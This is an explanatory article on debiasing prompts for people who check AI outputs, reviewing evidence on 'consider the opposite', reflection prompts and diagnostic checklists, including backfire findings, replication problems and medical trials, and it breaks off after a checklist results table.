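# Debiasing prompts for people who oversee AI: whom they help and whom they harm

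## What is a debiasing prompt, and what counts as helping an overseer?

A debiasing prompt is an instruction that a person receives while making a judgement, meant to reduce a systematic error in that judgement. Psychologists and medical educators have worked with such instructions for decades, and some people who check the work of AI systems now receive them too.

For example, a reviewer at a pension provider checks an AI model's answers to customers' questions before they are sent. One draft gives the age at which a customer can start drawing his pension. Before she can approve it, she has to fill in a box labelled "List reasons why this answer could be wrong." She may remember that the age changed for people born after a certain year, and catch a mistake. She may type "might be out of date", learn nothing from it, and approve the draft. Or the draft may be correct, but after two minutes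 of inventing objections she no longer trusts it and sends it back. The box is meant to help her catch mistakes, but it can lead to any of these three outcomes.

A debiasing prompt is given to the person overseeing the model, not to the model, though the wording can be the same for both. *Could you be wrong* (2025) asks language models a question that psychologists have long asked people.

The reviewer is an overseer, someone who judges whether an AI's output is correct or acceptable. Many overseers are paid raters who score or compare a model's answers. Developers then train models on those scores, so a mistake that raters make consistently can end up in the model. Other overseers are professionals who sign off on a machine's advice, such as a radiologist checking a suggested reading or a recruiter checking a ranked list. For these professionals, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European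 Commission's text, will require providers of high-risk systems to supply systems that let the people assigned to oversight stay aware of "automation bias" and override the output when they see fit.

### The biases

Axt and To explain in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) that, in research on judgement, a bias is the undue influence of information that should matter less or not at all. Three biases come up constantly when people check AI outputs.

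Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. Both definitions follow *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which is about people who judge answers from models more knowledgeable than they are. Anchoring is fixating on a first impression and adjusting too little when later information contradicts it. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* (Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning, 2016) describes it in doctors who settle on a diagnosis early.

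According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from that tradition, which covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The pension reviewer who approves a wrong age makes an error of commission. If her software also flagged doubtful drafts, and she approved a bad one because it wasn't flagged, she would be making an error of omission.

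The three biases have distinct definitions but are hard to tell apart in a reviewer. If she approves a wrong draft, she may have anchored on the AI's answer because she saw it first, trusted it because it came from a machine, or read the pension rules looking for agreement because she already half believed it. The remedy depends on which it was. A warning about trusting machines would probably do little for someone who sticks to any first answer, including her own.

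### Three families of prompt, and a related design

Axt and To group debiasing methods by whether they change a person's ability or motivation, how the person processes information, or how the decision is presented. Training aims to improve later decisions by building ability, while prompts act on the judgement at hand, mostly by changing how the person processes information.

The best-known debiasing prompt is "consider the opposite", an instruction to think of reasons why one's current answer could be wrong. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this cause, and their remedy is to make people consider those possibilities. They compared this instruction with a request to be as fair and unbiased as possible,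 which gives people a goal but no procedure for reaching it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* used a recent version, in which people about to be assessed by an algorithm first had to question their expectations of it: "Please write down some reasons for why and how you could be wrong". Axt and To suggest having parole board members state why the opposite decision might be appropriate.

The box on the pension reviewer's screen collects faults in the AI's answer, whereas "consider the opposite" means looking for reasons the overseer's own view might be wrong. These are the same task for a reviewer inclined to approve the draft. But if she already distrusts it, considering the opposite means looking for reasons the draft is fine, and a box that collects only faults strengthens her distrust.

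A reflection prompt is an instruction to pause and re-examine a judgement and the evidence for it. A short one might read, "Stop here. Reread the answer and its sources, then decide again." Medicine has a much longer one called deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step. The doctor reads the case and gives a diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, those that oppose it, and those she would expect if it were true but that are absent. Looking for absent findings is the least obvious step, because the case description doesn't mention them. She does the same for two alternative diagnoses, one at a time, and then ranks all the diagnoses by likelihood. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025)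 compiles reflection questions for people who use machine advice, starting with clinical decisions and drawing on the Socratic method.

A checklist is a fixed list of steps to carry out or possibilities to consider before deciding. Chew and colleagues offer one called TWED for use at the bedside. T stands for threats to life or limb, W for "What if I am wrong? What else could it be?", E for whether the evidence is sufficient, and D for dispositional factors, such as a chaotic ward or the doctor's feelings about the patient. They argue that a busy clinician may intend to double-check and then forget, so they tie the questions to a cue: if I have reached a first impression, then I must ask myself these four things.

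The families overlap a good deal. TWED is a checklist, but its W is a "consider the opposite" prompt, and Chew and colleagues list deliberate reflection as a checklist of eleven steps. Two prompts from the same family can therefore require quite different mental work, so a prompt's exact wording is a better guide to that work than its family name.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, more through interface design than through wording. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes three versions for a task about replacing ingredients in meals. In one, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, the suggestion stayed hidden unless they clicked to see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution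 Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that puts questions between an AI's draft and the user's final verdict, such as what the AI must have assumed when it planned a certain step.

Delaying advice keeps an overseer from anchoring on it before it appears, whereas she can skim past an instruction. But no interface can force her to think, and she may spend a 30-second delay checking her phone. Cognitive forcing also overlaps with prompting. Buçinca and colleagues follow medical usage and count checklists and diagnostic time-outs as cognitive forcing, and the reviewer's compulsory box is both a prompt and a form of cognitive forcing.

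### Judgements before and after

Suppose the pension provider tests whether the box helps. The reviewer gets 100 drafts, 50 of them wrong. She decides on each draft, fills in the box, and decides again. Her judgement is right if she approves a correct draft or sends back a wrong one. The figures are invented.

| | Right after the prompt | Wrong after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the prompt** | 56 | 9 |
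| **Wrong before the prompt** | 13 | 22 |

She was right 65 times before the prompt and 69 times after it, a gain of four points. A manager is most likely to see only that gain, but the prompt repaired 13 judgements and spoiled 9, so it created roughly two mistakes for every three it fixed. A different prompt might repair four judgements and spoil none, and most employers would surely prefer it even though the gain is the same. If a spoiled judgement costs the company twice what a repaired one saves, the prompt in the table does more harm than good.

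To interpret a table like this, researchers need a comparison group that decides twice without the prompt, because people change some answers on a second look whatever the instruction. In many experiments, one group judges with the prompt and another without it. Researchers then see only the totals, 65 and 69 in this example, and have to estimate statistically how many judgements or people the prompt made worse.

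### Two opposite mistakes

The table counts right and wrong judgements but doesn't separate the two kinds of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual terms. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose all 13 repaired judgements were about wrong drafts that the reviewer now caught, and all 9 spoiled ones were about correct drafts that she now sent back. Before the prompt, she approved 30 of the 50 wrong drafts and rejected 5 of the 50 correct ones. Afterwards she approved 17 wrong drafts and rejected 14 correct ones, so overreliance fell by almost half while underreliance nearly tripled.

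An evaluation that measured only overreliance would record a clear success and miss the needless rejections. Leaving them out is natural, because people who worry about AI oversight usually worry about rubber-stamping. The AI Act's clause on automation bias mentions over-relying but not needless rejection. Yet somebody has to redo the correct drafts that a reviewer rejects, and if the reviewer rejects enough of them, there is no longer a reason to have the AI.

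Some papers define "over-reliance" more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who had the right answer before they saw the AI's advice and then switched to the AI's wrong one. This isolates the damage that the advice did. The broad definition also includes people who started out wrong and accepted a wrong answer, so it counts every bad output that got through, which is what matters to the customer. Figures based on the two definitions can't be compared directly.

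An overseer who starts catching more wrong outputs may have become better at telling them from right ones, or may now need less evidence of error before calling an output wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, calls the ability to tell them apart sensitivity and the amount of evidence required the criterion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend the framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. Their overseers are language models, but the idea carries over to people.

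The pension reviewer could have produced nearly all of her change by lowering her threshold for rejecting a draft. She caught many more wrong drafts but also rejected many more correct ones. Her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell the two apart, barely changed by the usual measure, which compares those two rates. Accuracy alone cannot reveal this, and it can even stay the same while one kind of error replaces the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) calls this a hidden bias.

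Moving the line for accepting the AI's work can still be an improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats overreliance as a criterion that is too lenient towards the AI's work for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. The best place for the line depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a shift that helps in one workplace can do harm in another. Better sensitivity is more valuable because it can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it is harder to get from an instruction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, which have to be accessible and which the overseer has to be able to recognise. If the reviewer doesn't know that the pension age changed, listing reasons won't help her see the draft's mistake.

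### Four claims that sound alike

"The prompt doesn't work for everyone" can mean several things. The table below lists four, with invented changes in accuracy. The last row uses the pension reviewer's figures.

| Claim | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt fails on average | 0 overall | A randomised comparison with and without the prompt, large enough to rule out a useful gain |
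| It helps some people more than others | +8 in one group, +2 in another | A test of the difference between the two effects, called an interaction |
| It helps some people and harms others | +8 in one group, −4 in another | An effect reliably below zero in one group |
| It helps on some cases and harms on others | +26 on wrong drafts, −18 on correct ones | Separate results for wrong and correct outputs |

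An average effect of zero may mean that nobody changed or that gains and losses cancelled out. People also often mistake a prompt that helps some people more than others for one that harms some of them. If people who enjoy effortful thinking gain eight points and everyone else gains two, the trait is a moderator, meaning that the size of the effect depends on it, but everyone is still better off with the prompt. A gain too small to detect in one group is not harm either. To show that a prompt backfires, researchers have to show that some people do worse with it than they would have done without it. This can happen even in a group whose average effect is positive.

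The box could harm reviewers on some cases even if they all responded to it as this one did, doing better on wrong drafts and worse on correct ones. A test that used only wrong drafts would then show only the benefit. Differences between cases can also be mistaken for differences between people, and vice versa. If senior staff get the difficult queries, where the AI is often wrong, and juniors get the routine ones, where it is nearly always right, the box will seem to help seniors and harm juniors even though seniority makes no difference.

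The two kinds of harm also differ in what an employer can do about them. If a prompt harms certain people, an employer can try to identify them and not show it to them. If it harms judgements of correct drafts, the employer can't simply show it only when the draft is wrong, because nobody knows which drafts are wrong until someone has checked them.

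## When does "consider the opposite" work, and when does it backfire?

The box on the pension reviewer's screen closely resembles "consider the opposite", an instruction psychologists have tested for more than forty years, mostly on people who weren't using AI. The instruction corrected a bias in some experiments, did little in a stricter one, and made the bias worse in two much-cited ones.

### Where it has worked

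Lord and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, people read new evidence on a social issue. The bias at stake was biased assimilation, the habit of accepting evidence for one's own side and picking holes in evidence against it. In the second, people tested an impression of someone's personality, a task that tempts them to look only for signs that the impression is right. The researchers got people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by changing the materials so that the opposite possibility stood out. (Designs in which an AI supplies the opposing arguments resemble the second method.)

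In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than a request to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The request made the experimenters' aim more obvious, so it should have worked at least as well if people had only been trying to please. It was probably less effective because most people think they are already being fair.

The instruction has also reduced anchoring. In an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), car experts estimated a car's value after they were given a high or low figure. The figure influenced them less if they first gave reasons why it was inappropriate. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) built on that experiment with an online survey of 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK. Participants imagined running a town's public relations office and set a deadline for answering citizens' emails. They first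 considered whether the deadline should be longer or shorter than 2 working days or, in other groups, 90. Some also listed two reasons why 2 days might be too short, or why 90 might be too long.

Without the prompt, people who had seen the low number chose 3.7 days on average and people who had seen the high one chose 23.7. With the prompt, the averages were 5.2 and 19.0, so the gap shrank by about a third. In a second scenario, people rated a subordinate's performance out of 100, and the prompt cut the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups almost in half, from 18.6 points to 9.8. All four shifts were statistically significant, but large gaps remained in both scenarios.

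Managers and other employees seemed to respond differently to the prompt. With the 90-day anchor, employees shortened their deadlines after the prompt, but managers didn't do so significantly. With the low anchor for performance ratings, only managers adjusted. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't amount to an interaction, so these results don't establish that the prompt suits some people and not others. Managers made up under a third of the sample, so an effect of the same size was harder to detect among them. Nagtegaal and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and advise caution about it.

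These results don't apply directly to the pension provider, because neither judgement in the survey had a correct answer. A deadline of 19 days is no more accurate than one of 24. The experiment showed that people relied less on a number they had no good reason to rely on, but it couldn't show that they judged better. The researchers had also picked the anchors, so they could tell each person which way to argue, which earlier work had found more effective than asking for reasons in general. The pension provider can't do this, and if the age in a draft is right, two plausible reasons against it may move the reviewer away from the correct age.

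### A stricter test

A 2023 registered report tested whether "consider the opposite" reduces confirmation bias, and also tested a lesson about bias and a message about social norms (what other people do or approve of). In a registered report, the journal reviews and accepts the study's plan before the researchers collect their data, so it publishes the result whichever way it comes out.

People in the control group showed the bias in two ways. They preferred to read material that agreed with them (selective exposure), and they judged evidence more favorably when it agreed with them (biased assimilation). The norms message reduced selective exposure compared with the control group, but there was little evidence that "consider the opposite" or the lesson did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation.

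That last result is awkward because Lord and colleagues reported in 1984 that they had corrected the same bias, biased assimilation. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, and the two instructions may have differed in wording or in how seriously people took them. But a journal had committed to publishing the newer study before anyone knew the outcome, so on this bias it deserves more weight than the older success. The evidence on anchoring is stronger. The prompt in those studies named one number and asked for two reasons against it, and probably few people cared much about the number. Someone reading evidence about a political cause has a set of beliefs to protect. This difference could explain why the instruction worked better for anchoring, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

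### Two reasons or ten

At worst, the instructions in those two studies had no effect. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that debiasing can increase hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was likely all along. The usual remedy is to have people think of reasons why events might have turned out differently.

Students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some never learned who won. The experimenters told the others that either the British or the Gurkhas had won, then asked them to list either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won. One would expect listing 10 thoughts to weaken a person's sense that the outcome was inevitable more than listing 2.

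The 56 students in the first experiment judged how likely the alternative outcome had been. The 79 in the second judged how likely they would have considered the reported outcome if they hadn't known it. The second experiment also had a group that knew the outcome and listed nothing. The table shows the first experiment's answers subtracted from 100, which puts both experiments on the same scale.

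| What the students knew and did | Experiment 1: probability of the reported outcome | Experiment 2: probability of the reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | no such group | 58.2% |
| Knew it, asked for 2 alternatives | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Knew it, asked for 10 alternatives | 75.9% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, knowing the outcome raised its apparent probability by about 10 points, which is the ordinary hindsight bias. When people also tried to list ten alternatives, the increase was about 20 points, so the exercise doubled the bias it was meant to reduce. The difference between the group asked for ten alternatives and the group that listed nothing was statistically significant.

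People often cite this paper as evidence that two reasons help and ten harm. Nagtegaal and colleagues, for example, cite it to explain why their prompt asked for two. The evidence that two reasons help is thin. In the second experiment, students who listed two alternatives gave the known outcome a probability of 54.3%, against 58.2% for those who listed none, a difference well within chance. The students who listed two also didn't differ significantly from those who didn't know the outcome. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether listing two alternatives removed the bias, reduced it or had no effect.

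### Why ten might backfire

Sanna and colleagues attributed the backfire to how difficult the task felt. They drew on a 1991 study by Schwarz and others, in which people recalled either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled 12 had more evidence of their own assertiveness, yet rated themselves as less assertive. The proposed explanation is that people draw conclusions both from what they remember and from how hard it was to remember, so someone who struggles to recall 12 examples concludes that they must not be very assertive. When the researchers gave people another explanation for the difficulty, by playing music that was supposedly distracting, those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive.

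If this reasoning holds for hindsight, a student who thinks of two or three ways the Gurkhas could have won and then gets stuck will take her difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. The British victory will then look more inevitable to her than it did before she started. Students asked for ten alternatives did find the task harder, with a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale, against 3 for those asked for two. Most didn't reach ten, and the group averaged 6.7 thoughts in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second.

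In the second experiment, students who found the task harder also gave the known outcome a higher probability, with a correlation of .78. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because the calculation pools students asked for two alternatives with students asked for ten. Those asked for ten found the task harder and showed more bias, so a correlation would appear even if difficulty and bias were unrelated within that group.

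Sanna and Schwarz tested the mechanism more directly in a 2003 follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*. People listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 was again hard and again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend reversed. This fits the theory, because a person who thinks "I just don't know much about football" has no reason to infer anything about the game from her struggle, so she can judge the alternatives she did find on their merits.

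This could easily happen at the pension provider. Suppose its software demands five reasons why a draft could be wrong. The reviewer thinks of only two and decides that a draft so hard to fault must be fine. Her inference would make sense if she knew the pension rules well, since faults in a correct draft are hard to find. But if she doesn't know the rules, she has difficulty because of her own ignorance and can't conclude anything about the draft from it. A note under the box that faults can be hard to spot even in a wrong answer might help, but that is a guess by analogy with the 2003 result.

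### How far to trust the backfire

The two 2002 experiments had only 135 participants between them, but a more serious worry is that by January 2013, journals had retracted eight papers by Sanna, the first author of both hindsight papers (Retraction Watch, *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, 2013). The eighth was about feelings of ease in judgements of the past, a topic closely related to the hindsight work, and its data were invalid according to the retraction notice. Another of the eight dated from 2003 (Retraction Watch, *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna*, 2012). According to the notices for both papers, his co-authors were not responsible. The University of North Carolina set up an inquiry but never published its findings, so outsiders can't use them to decide whether the hindsight data are sound.

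Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna*, a 2021 post on a blog about the credibility of psychology, treats the 2002 and 2003 papers as not retracted. It adds that all nine effects from Sanna's papers in a large meta-analysis were bigger than one standard deviation, far larger than those in the rest of the field. It also notes that nobody had credibly replicated them. Asked about another hindsight paper he had written with Sanna, Schwarz replied that he had no reason to assume the patterns wouldn't replicate, since they agreed with many earlier studies.

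Much therefore depends on those other studies, which are also disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples. They found a medium-sized average effect, and how easy the task felt accounted for a third to a half of it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data and found that seven results from samples of fewer than ten people had inflated the estimate. After giving larger studies more weight and correcting for publication bias, it found an effect of practically zero. In a new set of 128 published tests, 83% were statistically significant, but the pattern of results suggested that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published everything.

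The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because it comes from a blog with a cause to argue, but the large replications support it. One project repeated 12 psychology experiments on a nationally representative American sample, and the only one that failed to replicate was the assertiveness study, which was repeated with 1,323 participants. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated that study with 661 people as part of a series of four. In three of the four, listing more examples felt harder, as the theory requires, but they found no evidence that this changed people's judgements of their confidence or assertiveness.

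The best remaining defence of the mechanism is that assertiveness was a poor judgement to test it on. Most people have known for years how assertive they are, and a minute of struggling won't change their minds. The Replication Index reanalysis allows that ease might matter more where people have little settled knowledge, such as when judging how expensive a shop is. An overseer checking an AI's answer on an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position. The effect may also disappear if the task is too hard. Schwarz wrote in the same correspondence that when a task was too obviously difficult, people blamed the task and inferred nothing about themselves. If so, asking for five reasons could be more dangerous than asking for fifty.

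The idea that long lists backfire is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Asking for two reasons instead of ten is still sensible, if only because it takes less time. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose two after trying their scenarios on a few academics and public employees, who generally found the first two reasons easy and slowed down at the third. They add that the right number may vary by case.

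The effect may also differ from person to person, but none of these experiments tested that. Sanna and colleagues randomly assigned students to the short list or the long one and didn't compare kinds of people. If five reasons are easy for a pensions specialist and hard for a new recruit, the same prompt could help the specialist and mislead the recruit, but this is an inference.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Hirt and others (2004) in which participants predicted which basketball team would win a division. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. Whether considering an alternative winner reduced bias depended on both the person and the alternative. It helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, when the alternative was easy to imagine, such as a different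 strong team. However, the experiment concerned how plausible the alternative was and didn't require a set number of reasons.

Munnich and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. They expected that people who had learned a study's result would find it harder to explain how it could have come out the other way. They found no reliable difference in difficulty, and little hindsight bias. They suggest that explaining one alternative had already debiased everyone. That would be encouraging for short prompts, but every participant had to explain an alternative, so there was no comparison group without the exercise.

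### Arguing as somebody else

A prompt can also backfire by asking people to imagine themselves as someone who holds the opposing view, though many would guess that this is the best way to consider the opposite. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* describes three preregistered experiments, with 2,734 participants in all, in which people wrote arguments against their own position. This exercise usually makes people more open to the other side, but those who did it while taking an opponent's perspective became less receptive to the opposing view and changed their attitudes less.

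The proposed explanation concerns values rather than difficulty. Someone who imagines an opponent writes the arguments that opponent would give, which rest on values the writer doesn't share. For example, if a person who cares mostly about personal freedom argues for a new tax in the voice of someone who cares mostly about equality, the case she writes won't persuade her. If she argued in her own voice, she might find a reason that does. Consistent with this explanation, the harm was smaller when people imagined an opponent whose overall values resembled their own.

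These experiments are much larger than the hindsight ones, and the researchers fixed their plans in advance, so this backfire is better established. It is also milder. Taking an opponent's perspective made a useful exercise less effective, but that doesn't mean it left people more entrenched than doing no exercise at all. The experiments also measured openness to a view, not whether the view was correct. Still, they give the pension provider a reason to ask the reviewer what would make *her* doubt a draft, rather than what a colleague who hates AI would say about it.

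### Does opposing information itself cause a backlash?

A broader fear behind much of this research is that people who meet arguments against their beliefs come to hold them more strongly. If that were common, every version of "consider the opposite" would be risky. The fear comes in large part from a 1979 experiment in which students for and against the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and reported moving further apart.

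Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for this effect where it should, in theory, be strongest. They gave 2,122 Americans evidence for or against gun control, days after the mass shooting in Orlando. They showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage, and gave 683 people with clear views on the death penalty updated versions of the 1979 materials. In each experiment, they estimated the effects separately for people who started on opposite sides.

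Of 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, and the other was close to zero. In the death penalty experiment, people who read two reports that the penalty deters crime believed in deterrence more than people who read two reports that it increases crime. The difference was almost the same among supporters and opponents, at about a point on a seven-point scale. Attitudes to the penalty itself also moved in the direction of the evidence, but less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. On gun control, most effects were tiny, but evidence against stricter laws clearly reduced support for them among people who had favoured them. Coppock (2016) had found the same across 20 experiments, with no subgroup moving away from the information it received.

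This is good evidence that reading opposing reasons doesn't usually make people hold their views more strongly, so that reaction is a less likely explanation for a harmful prompt. It is much weaker evidence about prompts themselves, because Guess and Coppock gave people the evidence. A reviewer who fills in a box has to produce her own, and she may come up with feeble reasons or none. She may also feel how hard it is to find reasons, or struggle to write arguments in an opponent's voice, and neither problem can arise when someone else supplies the evidence.

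The experiments also did not measure whether anyone became more accurate. People moved towards the evidence, which the researchers had made up in the death penalty experiment. An overseer who responds in the same way will be swayed by a good objection to a wrong draft, but also to some extent by a bad objection to a correct one. Guess and Coppock add that their main finding holds only for averages, so some people may have moved away from the evidence.

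## Do reflection and checklists help experts and novices alike?

Medical researchers have tested reflection prompts and checklists on trained people diagnosing cases with known answers, so they can count how often a prompt leads to the right answer. That was not possible in the surveys about deadlines or the experiments on hindsight.

On average, the prompts help a little. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) reviewed 29 controlled studies (2,732 participants) of tools meant to improve doctors' and students' reasoning while they diagnose. The results varied widely, partly because three studies trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. Without those three, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, about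 58% of people with a tool would do better than the average person without one.

Staal and colleagues looked for factors that made the gain larger and found none, but this is weak evidence that everyone benefits equally. Studies differ in their cases, tools and participants all at once, so comparing them can easily miss a difference between experts and novices. An experiment that gives both groups the same cases is a better test.

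### Doctors and students on hard cases

The best-known experiment of that kind is by Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making*. Doctors and medical students diagnosed routine and complex cases immediately, after thinking the case through, or after spending that time on something else. The third condition tested a then-popular claim that the unconscious mind handles complicated decisions better than conscious thought.

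The doctors did better on complex cases when they thought them through, but how they reached the diagnosis made no difference on routine cases. Thinking complex cases through didn't help the students, and the distraction improved their answers only on simple cases.

*Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, a later review by Mamede and Schmidt, describes what appears to be the same experiment in stronger terms. The doctors, who were hospital residents, improved by more than 35% on complex cases when they reflected. Reflection helped the students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse when they reflected than when they gave their first diagnosis. The 2010 paper's own summary concludes only that for novices "thinking does not help in those cases."

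Mamede and Schmidt explain the pattern by how difficult a problem is relative to what the person knows. A resident recognises a simple case at a glance, so reflection adds nothing. She can't recognise a complex case that way, but she knows enough to work it out. A student may need to work out even the simple case, and he doesn't know enough to solve the complex one however long he thinks about it. On this account, reflection helps people who have the relevant knowledge but haven't yet used it, whatever their level of expertise.

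The same review describes an experiment that fits this idea well. In the morning, some residents read a Wikipedia page about a disease. In the afternoon, they made more mistakes than residents who hadn't read it when diagnosing cases that resembled the disease but had other causes. After deliberate reflection, their accuracy recovered to the level of the residents who hadn't read the page. Presumably they had known enough to diagnose the cases all along, but the reading had made them think of the wrong disease.

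The evidence that reflection helps experts but harms novices is weaker than the 2010 result suggests. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined the 2010 data with three other studies of clinicians to test whether distraction led to better decisions than careful thought or an immediate answer. Of the five factors examined, only expertise made a significant difference. Distraction seemed to lower experts' performance by 0.14 standard deviations and raise novices' by 0.24.

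However, the confidence intervals for both experts and novices included zero, so the analysis suggests that the two groups responded differently to distraction but does not show that it harmed experts or helped novices. Even that difference is less certain than it looks, because several of the comparisons came from the same participants but were analyzed as if they were independent. Deliberation also did not consistently beat the alternatives. In one of the studies, doctors could think for as long as they needed and took a median of seven seconds.

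In a larger direct test, *Conscious versus unconscious thinking in the medical domain* (2014), Bonke, Zietse and colleagues had 86 experienced physicians and 57 students estimate the five-year survival chances of four fictitious patients, after either thinking or being distracted. The physicians did better overall, but the effect of thinking rather than being distracted didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The study isn't a close replication of the 2010 experiment, in which people followed a set procedure to reflect on diagnoses. Reflection has less to uncover in an estimate of survival than in a diagnosis, where it can turn up a disease that the doctor had overlooked.

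### What happens when students reflect

If students lack the knowledge to benefit, a large trial of only students should find little or no gain on difficult cases. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports such a trial, with 186 students in their fourth or fifth year. The control group wrote down the first diagnosis they thought of for each of four cases. The other students filled in a table, based on deliberate reflection, that asked for either two or six alternatives to their first diagnosis.

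The control group got 47% of the cases right. Students with the short table got 42% right and those with the long one 41%, differences well within chance. Among the students who reflected, Lambe and colleagues counted 30 changes from a wrong diagnosis to the right one and 40 from the right diagnosis to a wrong one. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is a poor result for an exercise that takes up to 15 minutes per case.

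The students' lists suggest where the exercise failed. The right diagnosis appeared in the table about 70% of the time, either as the first idea or as an alternative, but students chose it as their final answer only a little over 40% of the time. A prompt to consider alternatives helps people think of candidates, but these students had at least as much trouble choosing between them.

Lambe and colleagues suggest another explanation. Novices may already work through cases slowly, so even their "first impressions" come from analysis and a reflection prompt adds little. They also note that their cases were hard but not structurally complex, since no patient had a second disease. The trial included no experienced doctors, so it can't show that they would have gained from the same table.

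The study does bear on the worry that long lists backfire by making people surer of their mistakes. Students who had to find six alternative diagnoses managed only three on average, much as the students who had to find ten ways a war could have gone differently fell short. But their confidence in their first diagnosis changed no more than that of students who had to find two, so the longer list wasted time but did not backfire.

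Fink, Heitzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients*, gave 121 medical students two knowledge tests instead of inferring their knowledge from their career stage. The students then questioned simulated patients with shortness of breath, played by actors on video. Some students stopped to reflect halfway through each case, some reflected at the end, and some didn't reflect at all. On later patients, all three groups were about equally accurate, and students who knew more at the start didn't gain more from reflection.

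This seems to contradict the idea that reflection requires knowledge, especially since Fink and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses in which students with more prior knowledge gained more. But the experiment measured what students had learned for later cases, and a reflection prompt might improve the answer to the case at hand without teaching anything. Every student, including those in the control group, also watched an expert solve each practice case, which may have taught them more than the reflection could. And all of them were in their third to fifth year, so their range of knowledge was narrow and the experiment is not a strong test of whether doctors differ from students.

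### A checklist with the right answer missing

One remedy for people who struggle to think of the right diagnosis is a list of possibilities. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested both complete and incomplete lists in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated emergency patients with shortness of breath. For each patient, they could order up to 30 tests, such as an X-ray or a heart recording, and had to interpret the results themselves.

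Students in the control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. A third group got the same instruction and a checklist of 17 diagnoses. For each student, the checklist included the correct diagnosis for three of the six patients and omitted it for the other three, and the researchers swapped these two sets of patients between students. They also warned students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

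| What the students had | Right diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt and no checklist | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt and a checklist with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt and a checklist without it | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

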